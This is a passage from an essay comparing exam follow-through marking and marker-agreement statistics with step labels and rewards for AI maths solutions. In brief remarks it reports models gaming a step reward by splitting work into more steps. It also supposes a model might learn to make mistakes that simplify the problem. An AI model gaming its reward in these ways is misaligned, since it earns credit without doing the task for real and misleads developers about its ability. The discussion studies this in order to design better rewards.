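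None of these deductions is obviously right. A student who misreads a number has usually shown as much mathematics as one who reads it correctly, which favours a small deduction. But accuracy marks are for correct results, and the student has not produced any. A developer who wants markers to treat misread numbers consistently would have to choose a rule, since the general principle that a mistake should be penalised only once does not set the size of the penalty.

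### Why follow-through is harder to mark

The marker can compare each line with the scheme until the student makes an error, after which the scheme's values no longer apply. To mark Candidate A's last lines, the marker has to solve x² + 2x − 6 = 0, or at least check that −1 ± √7 satisfies it. If the next student evaluates 2³ as 5, the marker needs the roots of x² + 2x − 5 = 0 instead. The marker also has to notice any second error among these unfamiliar numbers and decide whether the new problem is still hard enough to justify the marks.

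A missing line makes this even harder. Another question in the Scottish paper asks students to rewrite 2x² + 20x + 3 by completing the square. Two students get the same wrong answer, 2(x + 10)² − 197. One of them writes 2(x² + 20x) + 3 first, which shows that they took out the factor of 2 incorrectly but then completed the square correctly for the expression they had. This student scores two out of three. The other starts at the next line, 2((x + 10)² − 100) + 3, and scores one. They may have reasoned the same way, but without the first line the marker can't see where the error ended and the correct working began.

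In *The ‘Marking Expertise’ projects*, Suto and Nádas looked for features that make GCSE maths and physics questions harder to mark accurately. They used 20 maths questions and 13 physics questions from OCR's June 2005 papers. A companion study had compared expert markers with graduates new to marking, and all the markers in each subject had marked the same sample of student answers. Suto and Nádas measured accuracy by how closely these markers' marks matched those of the principal examiner, who led the marking.

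The researchers then interviewed the two principal examiners. Using a method called the repertory grid, they had the examiners identify ways in which the questions differed from one another. Each difference became a feature, and the examiners rated every question on it, either from 1 to 5 or as yes or no. The researchers compared these ratings with the accuracy of the marking. In maths, four features appeared to affect accuracy, in combination with how hard the question was for students and how complex it was to mark:

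- whether the question involved follow-through marks;
- how far alternative answers were possible;
- how far the question was set in a context;
- how difficult the principal examiner thought it was to mark.

The summary of the project gives neither the size nor the direction of the follow-through effect, though Bramley reports that it lowered accuracy.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Twenty questions are too few to separate four overlapping features reliably, and Suto and Nádas could not establish whether the features interacted. The principal examiners who rated the questions also set the marks used to measure accuracy. Questions with follow-through probably also tend to have more marks, which could explain some of the lower accuracy. The definition of follow-through marks, "contingent on the award of other marks", could also include dependent marks.

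Another result from the project makes the explanation more plausible. Markers were more accurate on questions that needed only simple strategies, such as matching an answer to the scheme or scanning for a number, than on those where they had to evaluate or scrutinise the answer. Scrutinising means working out where a student went wrong and what they were trying to do. When a question has a single correct answer, the marker may only need to match a correct response to the scheme, but has to scrutinise the working behind a wrong one to decide whether it earns follow-through marks.

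Boards can work out some follow-through answers in advance. The Scottish instructions give them for Candidates A and B, so a marker who meets either mistake doesn't have to solve the new quadratic. A developer could have a program recompute the later lines of an AI solution from any wrong value. The program could confirm that x = 8/3 follows from 3x = 8, but the developer would still need a rule like the Scottish one to decide that solving 3x = 8 earns nothing.

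## How AI step labels treat work after a mistake

A Scottish examiner who sees Candidate A write 2³ = 6 keeps marking and awards two more marks. Most people who label AI solutions stop at the first mistake. They record where it is, then either leave the later steps unlabelled or count them all as wrong.

### First-error labelling and its defence

The usual reason for stopping at the first mistake is that "correct" has no clear meaning for the steps after it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so it is hard to call them either right or wrong.

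Researchers still rely on this argument in 2026. Gadetsky and colleagues train their PRM to predict the position of the first error for this reason. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes the correctness of single steps after an error as "ill-defined" and labels prefixes instead, marking every prefix that contains the first error as wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, add that people can determine where the first error is, but a step's true score is rarely well defined.

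The argument from ambiguity seems weaker than its popularity suggests. "Correct" is ambiguous here because it covers both whether the step follows from the earlier work and whether that work was right. Both questions have clear answers in the x = 2 example, which is a reason to ask them separately rather than stop asking them.

Stopping at the first mistake does have practical advantages. The annotator records only one number per solution and doesn't have to decide which later steps rely on the mistake, which can be unclear in a hard proof. Crediting later steps for following from earlier ones can also be too lenient, because a solution that uses both 2³ = 6 and 2³ = 8 implies that 6 = 8, and almost anything follows from that.

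ProcessBench tests how well models find the first error in a solution. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that judges every solution error-free scores 0.

Even experts with doctoral-level training in maths often disagreed about where the first error was. Zheng and colleagues had three experts mark each solution with the reference solution to hand. If the three disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were discarded because no three experts agreed. Among the solutions kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three experts had all agreed on only 48% of those with errors, compared with 80% of those without. In that set, 52% of the solutions with right final answers contained an error.

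Annotators also need rules about what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) does not count trying an approach that fails as an error, but it does count a false claim made along the way. In one example, a physics solution releases a body from height 2R at step 2, when the problem says R, and a separate mistake at step 7 produces the wrong answer. The first error is still the one at step 2. A first-error label can therefore record a mistake that had little effect and omit the one that produced the wrong answer.

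Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, show that people can label the steps after a mistake. Maths experts labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to competition problems. The instructions did not allow follow-through, so any step that contained a mistake or was derived from one was labelled wrong, and 42% of steps were. *Hard2Verify* used this rule because a competition solution must be entirely correct to get full points, but competition markers also give partial credit, as ProofBench's seven-point schemes do.

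These solutions were much harder to mark than ProcessBench's. A PRM with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task on these solutions. Weaker models did badly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

### Checking each step against its premises

The premise links that Mukherjee and colleagues add to a solution offer a way to label later steps without deciding whether they are "correct" overall. Their method has three stages:

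1. A language model lists the premises of each step, meaning the earlier steps needed to check it.
2. The model looks for native errors. It checks the step on its own for mathematical mistakes, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed the second stage but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an inherited error.

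In Candidate A's solution, x(x + 2) = 6 fails at the second stage. The quadratic x² + 2x − 6 = 0 follows from that line, its only premise, so it passes. The final line follows from the quadratic, so it passes too. The program then traces both lines back to the mistake and labels them inherited errors.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on four sets of maths problems, using correct solutions, wrong solutions, and correct solutions in which GPT-4o had inserted an error. In the baseline, the same models saw the whole solution up to each step and labelled it directly. Checking each step against its premises raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

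The improvement was largest for inherited errors. In wrong solutions to primary-school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it saw everything and 45% when it used premises. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figure rose from 12% to 58%. Even with premises, both models missed more than 40% of these errors.

It also made the models harsher on sound work. On correct solutions to competition problems, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, so it wrongly failed more than a fifth of the steps. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 60% to 55% overall on those problems. These figures treat another model's labels as correct, but two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with five of the error labels.

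The method could also mislabel a correction. Suppose Candidate A had added the line "But 2³ is 8, so x(x + 2) = 8". This line mentions the mistake in order to reject it. If the model lists the mistaken line as a premise, the program will label the correction an inherited error.

Distinguishing kinds of link would prevent this. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 kinds, including one for a step inferred from another and one for a step that contradicts or corrects another. With these labels, a program could trace errors through the inferences and ignore the corrections. Pairs of annotators working independently on 31 solutions agreed closely about which steps were linked and how.

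### Error propagation and cessation

Yang, He and colleagues focus mainly on corrections, and give annotators two rules for steps that come after a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a milder version of the propagation rule. Even after a mistake, a valid step counts as correct if it only restates or organises existing content. A step is wrong if it uses the mistake to advance the argument, for example to rule out an answer. Candidate A's last line would fail under this version, but two annotators could easily disagree about whether the quadratic only reorganises the line above it.

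To see whether existing PRMs cope with self-correction, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with right final answers. In one set, every step was right. In the other, the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often three PRMs judged the solutions to be correct:

| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
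| Math-Shepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Part of this drop may come from the labelling convention rather than poor judgement. Under prefix correctness, a self-corrected solution contains an error, so a PRM that learned that standard perfectly would fail the whole second set. But a developer who used such a PRM to choose between solutions would tend to reject those in which the model corrected its own mistakes.

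Yang and colleagues then had a language model apply their two rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. On a test of single steps, the resulting PRM had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. The rival passed 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it passed were correct. For the new PRM, the figures were 81% and 85%.

The test probably favoured the new PRM, because the researchers' own model wrote the solutions and the labels presumably followed the researchers' rules. Picking the best of 64 solutions is a fairer comparison, because it depends only on the final answers. In that comparison, the new PRM reached 81.6% on 500 competition problems, against 77.8% for the next best, and tied for first on 30 harder ones.

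Self-correction also distorts Monte Carlo labels. A wrong step can be labelled correct because the model continuing from it fixes the mistake, and whether this happens depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues had two different models continue from the same steps, the labels matched for only 79% of steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct such labels by having a language model read the later working. The step counts as wrong if the later working had to fix a flaw that began there.

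Gan and colleagues build recovery into the PRM itself. For each step t, their model estimates a break probability αₜ, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that it resolves an earlier one. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If the reasoning is certainly sound before the step 2³ = 6 and the model gives that step a break probability of 0.9, the score falls to 0.1. If the next line corrects the mistake and has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new error, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If the repair probability were fixed at zero, the score would measure prefix correctness and stay at 0.1.

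Gan and colleagues retrained their PRM with repair fixed at zero. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the PRM guided a search for solutions, and by 2.2 points when it supplied rewards for training. The score on ProcessBench fell by 1.3 points, even though that test concerns only the first error. The model had to learn about repair largely from final answers, because its step labels came from PRM800K, where labelling stops at the first error.

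### Candidate A under each convention

Candidate A's solution has four steps, one for each mark in the Scottish scheme. The conventions label them as follows, with invented figures for step value:

| Convention | log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3 | x(x + 2) = 6 | x² + 2x − 6 = 0 | x = √7 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First error | Right | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Prefix correctness | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
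| Propagation and cessation | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Premise links | Correct | Native error | Inherited error | Inherited error |
| Step value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

All six treat the first two steps in much the same way and differ only on the rest. Step value falls gradually because a model continuing from the second or third line might still correct the mistake. It reaches 0 at the end because the solution is finished and its answer is wrong; the correct answer is 2.

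Prefix correctness and propagation give identical labels here because Candidate A never corrects the mistake. If the solution continued with "But 2³ is 8, so x(x + 2) = 8", that line would be labelled wrong under prefix correctness and right under cessation, and its step value would be close to 1.

### A label with two parts

Recording two facts about each step is enough to reconstruct most of the table. One is whether the step is locally valid, and the other is whether its premises are sound, meaning that every earlier step it uses is valid and also has sound premises. For Candidate A, step 1 is valid with sound premises, step 2 is invalid with sound premises, and steps 3 and 4 are valid with unsound premises.

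In symbols, let vₜ be 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it isn't, and let Pₜ be the set of its premises. Whether those premises are sound is

$$s_t = \prod_{j \in P_t} v_j s_j$$

with sₜ = 1 for a step that uses no earlier step. A marker therefore only has to judge validity and identify the premises, and a program can work out the second part of the label. The other labels follow from v and s:

| Convention | How to derive it |
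|---|---|
| First error | The earliest step with v = 0 |
| Prefix correctness | Right if v = 1 for this step and all earlier ones |
| Propagation and cessation | Right if v = 1 and s = 1 |
| Premise links | Native error if v = 0; inherited error if v = 1 and s = 0; otherwise correct |
| Candidate A's exam marks | One mark for each step with v = 1 |

The last row works for Candidate A but not for every student. If a student expands the brackets wrongly and reaches 3x = 8, solving that equation is a valid step, but the Scottish scheme gives no mark for it because it is too easy. At boards that use method marks, an invalid step can also earn a mark. A developer who wanted to reproduce exam marks would have to add rules about difficulty and method.

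Step value is the only label that no such rule can supply, because it depends on what a particular model would write next.

A premise can be unsound even when it is true. Candidate F reached the true equation x(x + 2) = 8 through two errors that cancelled out. The next step, to x² + 2x − 8 = 0, is valid, but it gets s = 0 because the equation before it was not properly derived. This label will seem too strict to a developer who cares only about whether the current equation is true.

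A solution can also consist entirely of valid steps and still not answer the question, for instance by stopping at the quadratic. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) therefore has annotators judge the whole solution separately from its steps. They ask whether its claims would establish the answer if they were all true, and ignore whether each one is sound, so a solution with unsound steps can still pass this check.

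### Rewarding the work before the mistake

A developer can record all of this and reward only part of it. Liu and colleagues use a PRM only to find the first mistake, and they reward the steps before it. They were prompted by a sample of 3,000 failed solutions from training, of which 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, the steps before the first mistake made up 34% of the solution.

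A solution with the right answer gets a reward of 1, as usual. In a failed solution, the tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average reward across the group of attempts. Suppose every attempt fails, with the first mistake a third of the way through. The average is about 0.17, so the early tokens end up with about +0.33 and the later ones with −0.17. With an outcome reward alone, every token would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from these attempts.

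Liu and colleagues compared this with three other rewards. Each figure is the average accuracy on eight sets of problems:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer plus average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of steps before the mistake, applied to the whole solution | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Steps before the mistake | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

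The third and fourth rewards both depend on where the first mistake is. The third gives every token in the solution the same credit, including those in the mistake, and did worse than GRPO on two of the three models. Which tokens get the credit seems to matter as much as knowing where the mistake is.

The method did not work well at first because models learned to split their work into more and more steps, so that part of what would have been one long wrong step counted as correct. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last stretch of work before the mistake, up to the length of the problem's text, and the number of steps fell substantially. On a solution as short as Candidate A's, this change would probably remove the reward altogether.

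They also report that the start of a failed solution can be worth keeping. On 8 of 30 hard problems, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one continuation from the correct part of a failed attempt succeeded. However, they ran 32 continuations from each failed attempt, or up to about 1,000 per problem, so some of these successes may have come from the extra tries.

These results don't show how to treat valid steps after a mistake, because the method penalises all such steps when the solution fails. If a model corrects its first mistake and then makes another, training discourages the correction too.

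### Should valid work after a mistake earn reward?

One argument for rewarding correct work after a mistake is that marking it wrong teaches a PRM something false. Marking Candidate A's quadratic as wrong implies that x² + 2x − 6 = 0 doesn't follow from x(x + 2) = 6. A defender of prefix correctness would reply that the label describes the whole solution so far, which does contain an error. But a PRM can learn that only if it detects the earlier mistake of taking 2³ to be 6. Otherwise, it can learn only from correct algebra labeled "wrong".

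Leaving the later steps unlabelled avoids the false lesson but discards a lot of material. If on average the first 34% of a failed solution is correct, first-error labelling provides only one label in the remaining two-thirds, the one for the mistake itself. That part also contains valid algebra, new mistakes and attempts at correction, which a PRM will have to score when it is used on complete solutions.

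These are good reasons to record later steps accurately, but weaker reasons to reward them. Exam boards give follow-through marks largely to be fair to students, and a model has no grade that could be unfair. The closest equivalent in training is the risk that penalising valid algebra after a mistake makes a model worse at algebra in general. But the model might equally learn only to avoid carrying on after a mistake.

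A model in training can learn to go back to earlier steps, which a student can't do once the script has gone to the examiner. Lee and colleagues found that solutions contained an average of 19 checks on recent steps and six on a complete answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the new version was more likely to be right.

Once a model has written x(x + 2) = 6, its most useful next step is to correct the 6 to 8, because 2³ = 8. If expanding the brackets gets the same reward, the step rewards do not favour the correction. An outcome reward would still favour it, but on hard problems where every attempt fails, only the step rewards can guide the model.

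Exams reward students for going back to fix mistakes. If a Scottish student crosses out wrong working and replaces it, the examiner marks only the replacement, so the student can still get full marks. If the student leaves two attempts at the same method and doesn't say which is final, the lower mark counts. Cessation resembles the first rule because a mistake the model has corrected doesn't count against the steps that follow.

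Credit for valid steps could also encourage mistakes that simplify the problem. A model that expands x(x + 2) as x + 2x only has to solve 3x = 8, which takes one easy, valid step. Exam boards guard against this by requiring the later work to be about as difficult as the original. Local validity includes no such requirement, and over many attempts in training a model could learn which mistakes make the remaining marks easier to earn.

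How much these labels matter depends on whether the model builds on its wrong steps. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models don't use most of their wrong steps to reach the final answer, so many of the disputed rewards would fall on reasoning that the model later drops.

On balance, there is a strong case for recording inherited errors separately, but not for giving them full reward. A cautious developer could reward corrections and exclude inherited errors from training, rather than give them a reward of 0, because subtracting the group average usually turns a 0 into a penalty.

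### An experiment to settle the reward

With a two-part label, a developer can vary the reward without relabelling anything. Let λ be the share of full credit that a valid step earns when its premises are unsound:

$$r_t = v_t\,(s_t + \lambda(1-s_t))$$

Setting λ = 1 gives full follow-through, and setting λ = 0 gives the propagation rule. In both cases, a correction with sound premises receives full reward and a native error receives none.

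The experiment would train copies of one model on the same problems with the same outcome reward. One group of copies would use λ = 1, another would use λ = 0, and a third would exclude inherited errors from the training update. The problems should include some that the model almost always fails, since step rewards matter most there. Each version would need several runs, because methods in this area often differ by only a couple of points.

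The problems should also be ones where a program can check each line, such as solving equations, because language models still miss so many inherited errors that their labels could hide the effect of λ.

Accuracy on new problems would be the main result, but it wouldn't show why one reward did better. The researchers should also give each trained model unfinished solutions with a planted mistake, such as x(x + 2) = 6, and count how often it goes back to correct it. They should check whether models trained with λ = 1 make more mistakes that simplify the problem.

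If full follow-through raised accuracy without making models correct their mistakes less often, developers would have good reason to copy the exam boards. If accuracy stayed the same and models corrected their mistakes less often, developers should keep the inherited-error label as a record but not reward steps that carry it. The third group would show whether penalising those steps is better than ignoring them.

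## Measuring and controlling disagreement between markers

Two markers will sometimes label the same step differently, however carefully a developer defines the labels. Exam boards measure how often this happens and intervene while marking is still under way. Developers have just as much reason to do both, because a PRM learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones.

### Statistics for agreement

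Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, uses an invented example in which one marker marks 90 answers to three-mark questions, and the correct marks are known:

| Correct mark | Marker gives 0 | Marker gives 1 | Marker gives 2 | Marker gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on the diagonal, which is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Agreement within a tolerance of one mark also counts answers whose marks differ by one, which raises the share to 86 out of 90, or 96%.

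The mean signed difference is the average of the marker's mark minus the correct mark. Here it is −0.12, so the marker is slightly severe on average. Severe and generous marks cancel out in this measure, so a very inconsistent marker could still score 0. The mean absolute difference, here 0.28 marks, ignores the sign so that they don't cancel out.

None of these figures allows for agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa does, by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. The chance figure assumes that each marker gives out the same proportions of each mark as before, but at random:

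$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Bramley's example $p_e$ is 0.27, which makes kappa 0.70.

Kappa treats a marker who is three marks out the same as one who is one mark out. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

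Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got mark i from one marker and mark j from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A three-mark disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-mark disagreement. In the example, weighted kappa is 0.79, higher than ordinary kappa because most disagreements were by a single mark.

Step labels are usually just right or wrong, which leaves fewer options. Every label is within one mark of every other, so a tolerance is useless, and the two kinds of kappa are equal. The choice is between exact agreement and kappa, and kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose two markers label 1,000 steps and agree on 940 of them:

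| Share each marker calls wrong | Both say right | Both say wrong | They disagree | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 70 | 60 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 470 | 470 | 60 | 94% | 0.88 |

In the first row, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. In the second row, chance agreement is 0.5.

Bramley advises exam boards against using kappa, because a board already assumes its markers do better than chance and wants to know how far they fall short of perfection. Kappa also changes with the mix of marks, as the table shows, even if the markers are equally careful.

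That sensitivity is partly useful for step labels. When one marker in the first row calls a step wrong, the other agrees only 70% of the time, compared with 94% in the second row. First-error labelling depends on those calls. A marker who passed every step without reading it would agree with a careful colleague on 90% of the steps in the first row, but kappa would be 0. The safest course is to publish the full table of counts, which Bramley also considers the most informative, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

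Rare errors also make agreement harder to measure. If two markers label 500 steps and agree on 94% of them, the standard error of that percentage is about one percentage point. But if the first marker called only 50 of those steps wrong, and the second agreed on 70% of the 50, the standard error of the 70% is about 6.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because steps from the same solution are not independent.

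### How consistent exam marking is in England

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, Ofqual) used the exam boards' monitoring data from summer 2017. The data covered 453 components (mostly single exam papers) in 19 subjects, with about 16.4 million marking events, of which about 198,000 came from double marking and the rest from seeds.

The researchers wanted a measure that means the same thing in every subject, so they calculated the probability that a student receives the definitive grade. This is the grade the student would get if every answer received its definitive mark. The calculation has four stages:

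1. For each question, find the mean and standard deviation of the differences between examiners' marks and definitive marks.
2. Add the means, and add the variances (the squared standard deviations), to get the likely error in a whole paper or qualification.
3. Treat that error as normally distributed, and work out how likely it is to push each possible total across a grade boundary.
4. Average the results over the totals that students actually got.

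Suppose the error in a total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two marks, and a grade runs from 50 to 59. A student who deserves 55 has about a 98% chance of getting the right grade, but one who deserves 50 has only about a 60% chance, because losing a single mark would put them in the grade below.

Across the 86 qualifications with complete data, the probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a maths qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

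Marking explains only part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.52. If the grade in the example ran only from 50 to 54, a student in the middle of it would have a 79% chance of the right grade, although the marking was no worse. An exam that bunches students together therefore gets a lower figure than one that spreads them out. The probability was always higher for a whole qualification than for its separate papers, because errors on different papers partly cancel and the qualification's grade boundaries are further apart. A label on a single step doesn't get this benefit of combining results.

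The method also assumes that the definitive mark is correct and that examiners mark seeds without knowing that mark. Some examiners may have helped set a seed's mark, or may remember feedback from marking the same seed before, and either would make marking look more consistent than it is. However, comparing every examiner with a single mark is strict when an answer could reasonably get either of two marks.

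The seeds also have to be about as hard to mark as ordinary answers. Rhead and colleagues point out that a board could easily improve its figures by choosing simple seeds. That would weaken the check on live marking, which is partly why they urge caution about using the metrics as targets. A labelling supplier would face the same temptation if it chose the seeds and the company judged it on agreement with them.

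*Marking consistency studies*, a separate exercise by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, gives some reassurance about the method. The researchers recruited up to eight examiners for each of 23 exam papers and had the examiners for each paper mark the same 100 scripts. The marks varied slightly more than in the live data, perhaps because less was at stake, but the papers with the most variation were largely the same under both methods. The researchers excluded 24 of the 173 recruits because the principal examiner rated their marking "problematic", so the results show how closely markers agree after a board has removed its weakest ones. Of those excluded, 21 marked English language or literature and none marked maths.

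#### Newer figures

The 2017 metrics still appear to be the main official evidence. When a member of Parliament asked about the quality of marking, Ofqual (2025) referred to its published metrics and gave no new numbers.

In the national tests that children in England take at the end of primary school, markers gave the definitive mark to 99.3% of seeds in 2025, according to Ofqual's *National assessments regulation annual report 2025* (2025). This figure is for single answers, so it isn't comparable with the 0.96 for maths, which is for grades. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a paper with 50 answers would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one mark that differed from the definitive one.

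The latest data for GCSEs and A levels cover marks that schools asked the exam boards to review. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) shows that schools challenged 4.6% of the grades awarded in summer 2025 and that the boards changed 1.1% of all grades. In GCSE maths, the average change to a reviewed paper was 0.6 marks, including papers whose marks did not change. Ofqual scheduled the summer 2026 figures for release on 10 December 2026.

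These reviews can't show how common marking errors are overall, because schools choose which papers to send. Sherwood (2026), in *How many exam grades include marking errors?*, nevertheless treats the challenged grades as roughly representative and infers that between 24% and 66% of all grades might contain a marking error. Schools can look at the marked scripts before deciding whether to request a review, but Sherwood argues that this has little effect on which papers they send, since reviewers found no error in 61.2% of the papers. The 61.2% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it might have been much higher for papers picked at random. Among GCSE marks that changed on review, 69.7% went up, which suggests that schools were choosing papers that looked undermarked.

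### How mathematicians differ over proofs

Maths exams do well on these measures partly because most questions are short and have a mark scheme. Mathematicians who judge proofs without a scheme agree less often. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

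Discussion might not have helped much. Participants who had accepted the argument usually kept their original view when the researchers showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This suggests that the participants disagreed about how much a proof has to justify, and hadn't merely overlooked a flaw.

The disagreement may be limited to borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but had a strong consensus on typical proofs. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual arguments.

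Partial credit leaves more room for disagreement than a verdict of valid or invalid. Ma and colleagues gave the experts who marked ProofBench a marking scheme for each problem because partial credit is otherwise highly subjective and inconsistent from one solution to the next.

Mathematicians' marks may also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, re-analysed interviews that Miller, Infante and Weber first reported in 2018. Nine mathematicians at one American university read three short proofs with some details missing, such as the definition of a new variable. One proof showed that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, then that a student had written them.

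Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they came from a colleague. Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in that setting, and some thought the gaps might be useful for teaching. They were more critical when the same text came from a student, and their scores out of ten varied. They always read the colleague's version first, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof a second time. Being stricter with the student was also partly reasonable, since a lecturer who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in, whereas a student may not.

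Exam boards hide the student's name and school so that markers' expectations of the student don't affect the mark. A developer could similarly hide which model wrote a solution. Otherwise, labellers might give a model with a good reputation credit for missing steps and penalise a weaker one for the same gaps.

### Marking errors and legitimate differences

Ofqual distinguishes between marking errors and legitimate differences of judgement. Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, tested a scheme by Black and Newton that divides disagreements into two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty. The examples and remedies below apply it to step labels:

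| Source of disagreement | What goes wrong | Example with step labels | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | The marker doesn't follow the rules | Stops at the first mistake when the task is to label every step | Retraining, or software that requires every label |
| Attentional error | The marker's concentration lapses | Reads x − 4 as x + 4 | Seeds or a second marker |
| Inferential uncertainty | The answer contains too little evidence | "The other case is similar", with no working | A "can't tell" label |
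| Definitional uncertainty | The scheme is too imprecise to settle the matter | A true claim with no justification | A more precise scheme |

To test the categories, Morin and colleagues recruited experienced examiners in biology and English language. Each marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 others that already had marks, changing a mark only if it was an error. The researchers then picked answers that had received different marks and discussed them with the examiners.

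All 64 biology answers and all 56 English answers fitted at least one category. Most of the biology answers involved inferential uncertainty, because examiners had to guess what the student meant, while most of the English answers involved definitional uncertainty. Experienced examiners also made plain errors. On 21 of the biology answers, at least one examiner gave a mark that the principal examiner and others considered outside any acceptable reading of the scheme.

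The study used answers chosen for their difficulty, so these numbers don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs in normal marking. It also didn't cover maths. Marking AI solutions probably involves both kinds of uncertainty, since models sometimes leave out working and labelling instructions often leave terms such as "major mistake" open to interpretation.

How a developer should respond to low agreement depends on why the markers disagree. Giving markers extra training can reduce their errors, but it can't recover working that the model never wrote. If two competent markers disagree because the instructions allow both labels, making one of them change their label raises agreement without improving accuracy. It would be better to keep both labels until someone has clarified the instructions.

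### How boards set definitive marks

To settle disputes, some boards have a single senior examiner set definitive marks and others use a panel, according to *A review of literature on item level marker agreement*. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* gives mainly practical reasons for trusting one principal examiner. One person can settle disputed marks when a school asks for a review. That person's marks also give the board a standard to check other examiners against before anyone else has started marking.

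If most examiners give a seed the same mark and that mark differs from the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong. A developer could easily check for such errors by listing the seeds on which labellers most often agree with one another but not with the official label.

In *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses*, Suto, Bramley and Black (2010) studied how panels reach these decisions. Two observers attended five meetings, each for an exam in a different subject, where senior examiners fixed the marks for 2,025 answers. The observers timed the discussion of each answer. They also rated how hard it was to reach agreement and how far the panel encouraged and discussed its members' views.

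In all five subjects, long or contentious panel discussions of an answer predicted lower agreement among the examiners who later marked it as a seed. How fully the panel had heard its members' views predicted agreement in only some subjects. Discussing a hard answer at length may well help a panel reach a better decision, but it doesn't make the answer easier to mark for examiners who missed the discussion.

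A developer could record the same information with very little extra work whenever a team agrees on its reference labels. Solutions that the team argued over are useful for training labellers and revising the scheme, but less suitable for deciding whom to dismiss, because a labeller who gets one wrong may only have agreed with the panel members whose view was not adopted.

### Seeds, tolerances and double marking

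After standardisation, boards rely mainly on seeds to check on-screen marking. Typically about one in 20 of the answers an examiner sees is a seed, though in the primary school tests it is about one in 40. Each seed has a tolerance, and a mark outside it may lead the board to retrain or stop the examiner.

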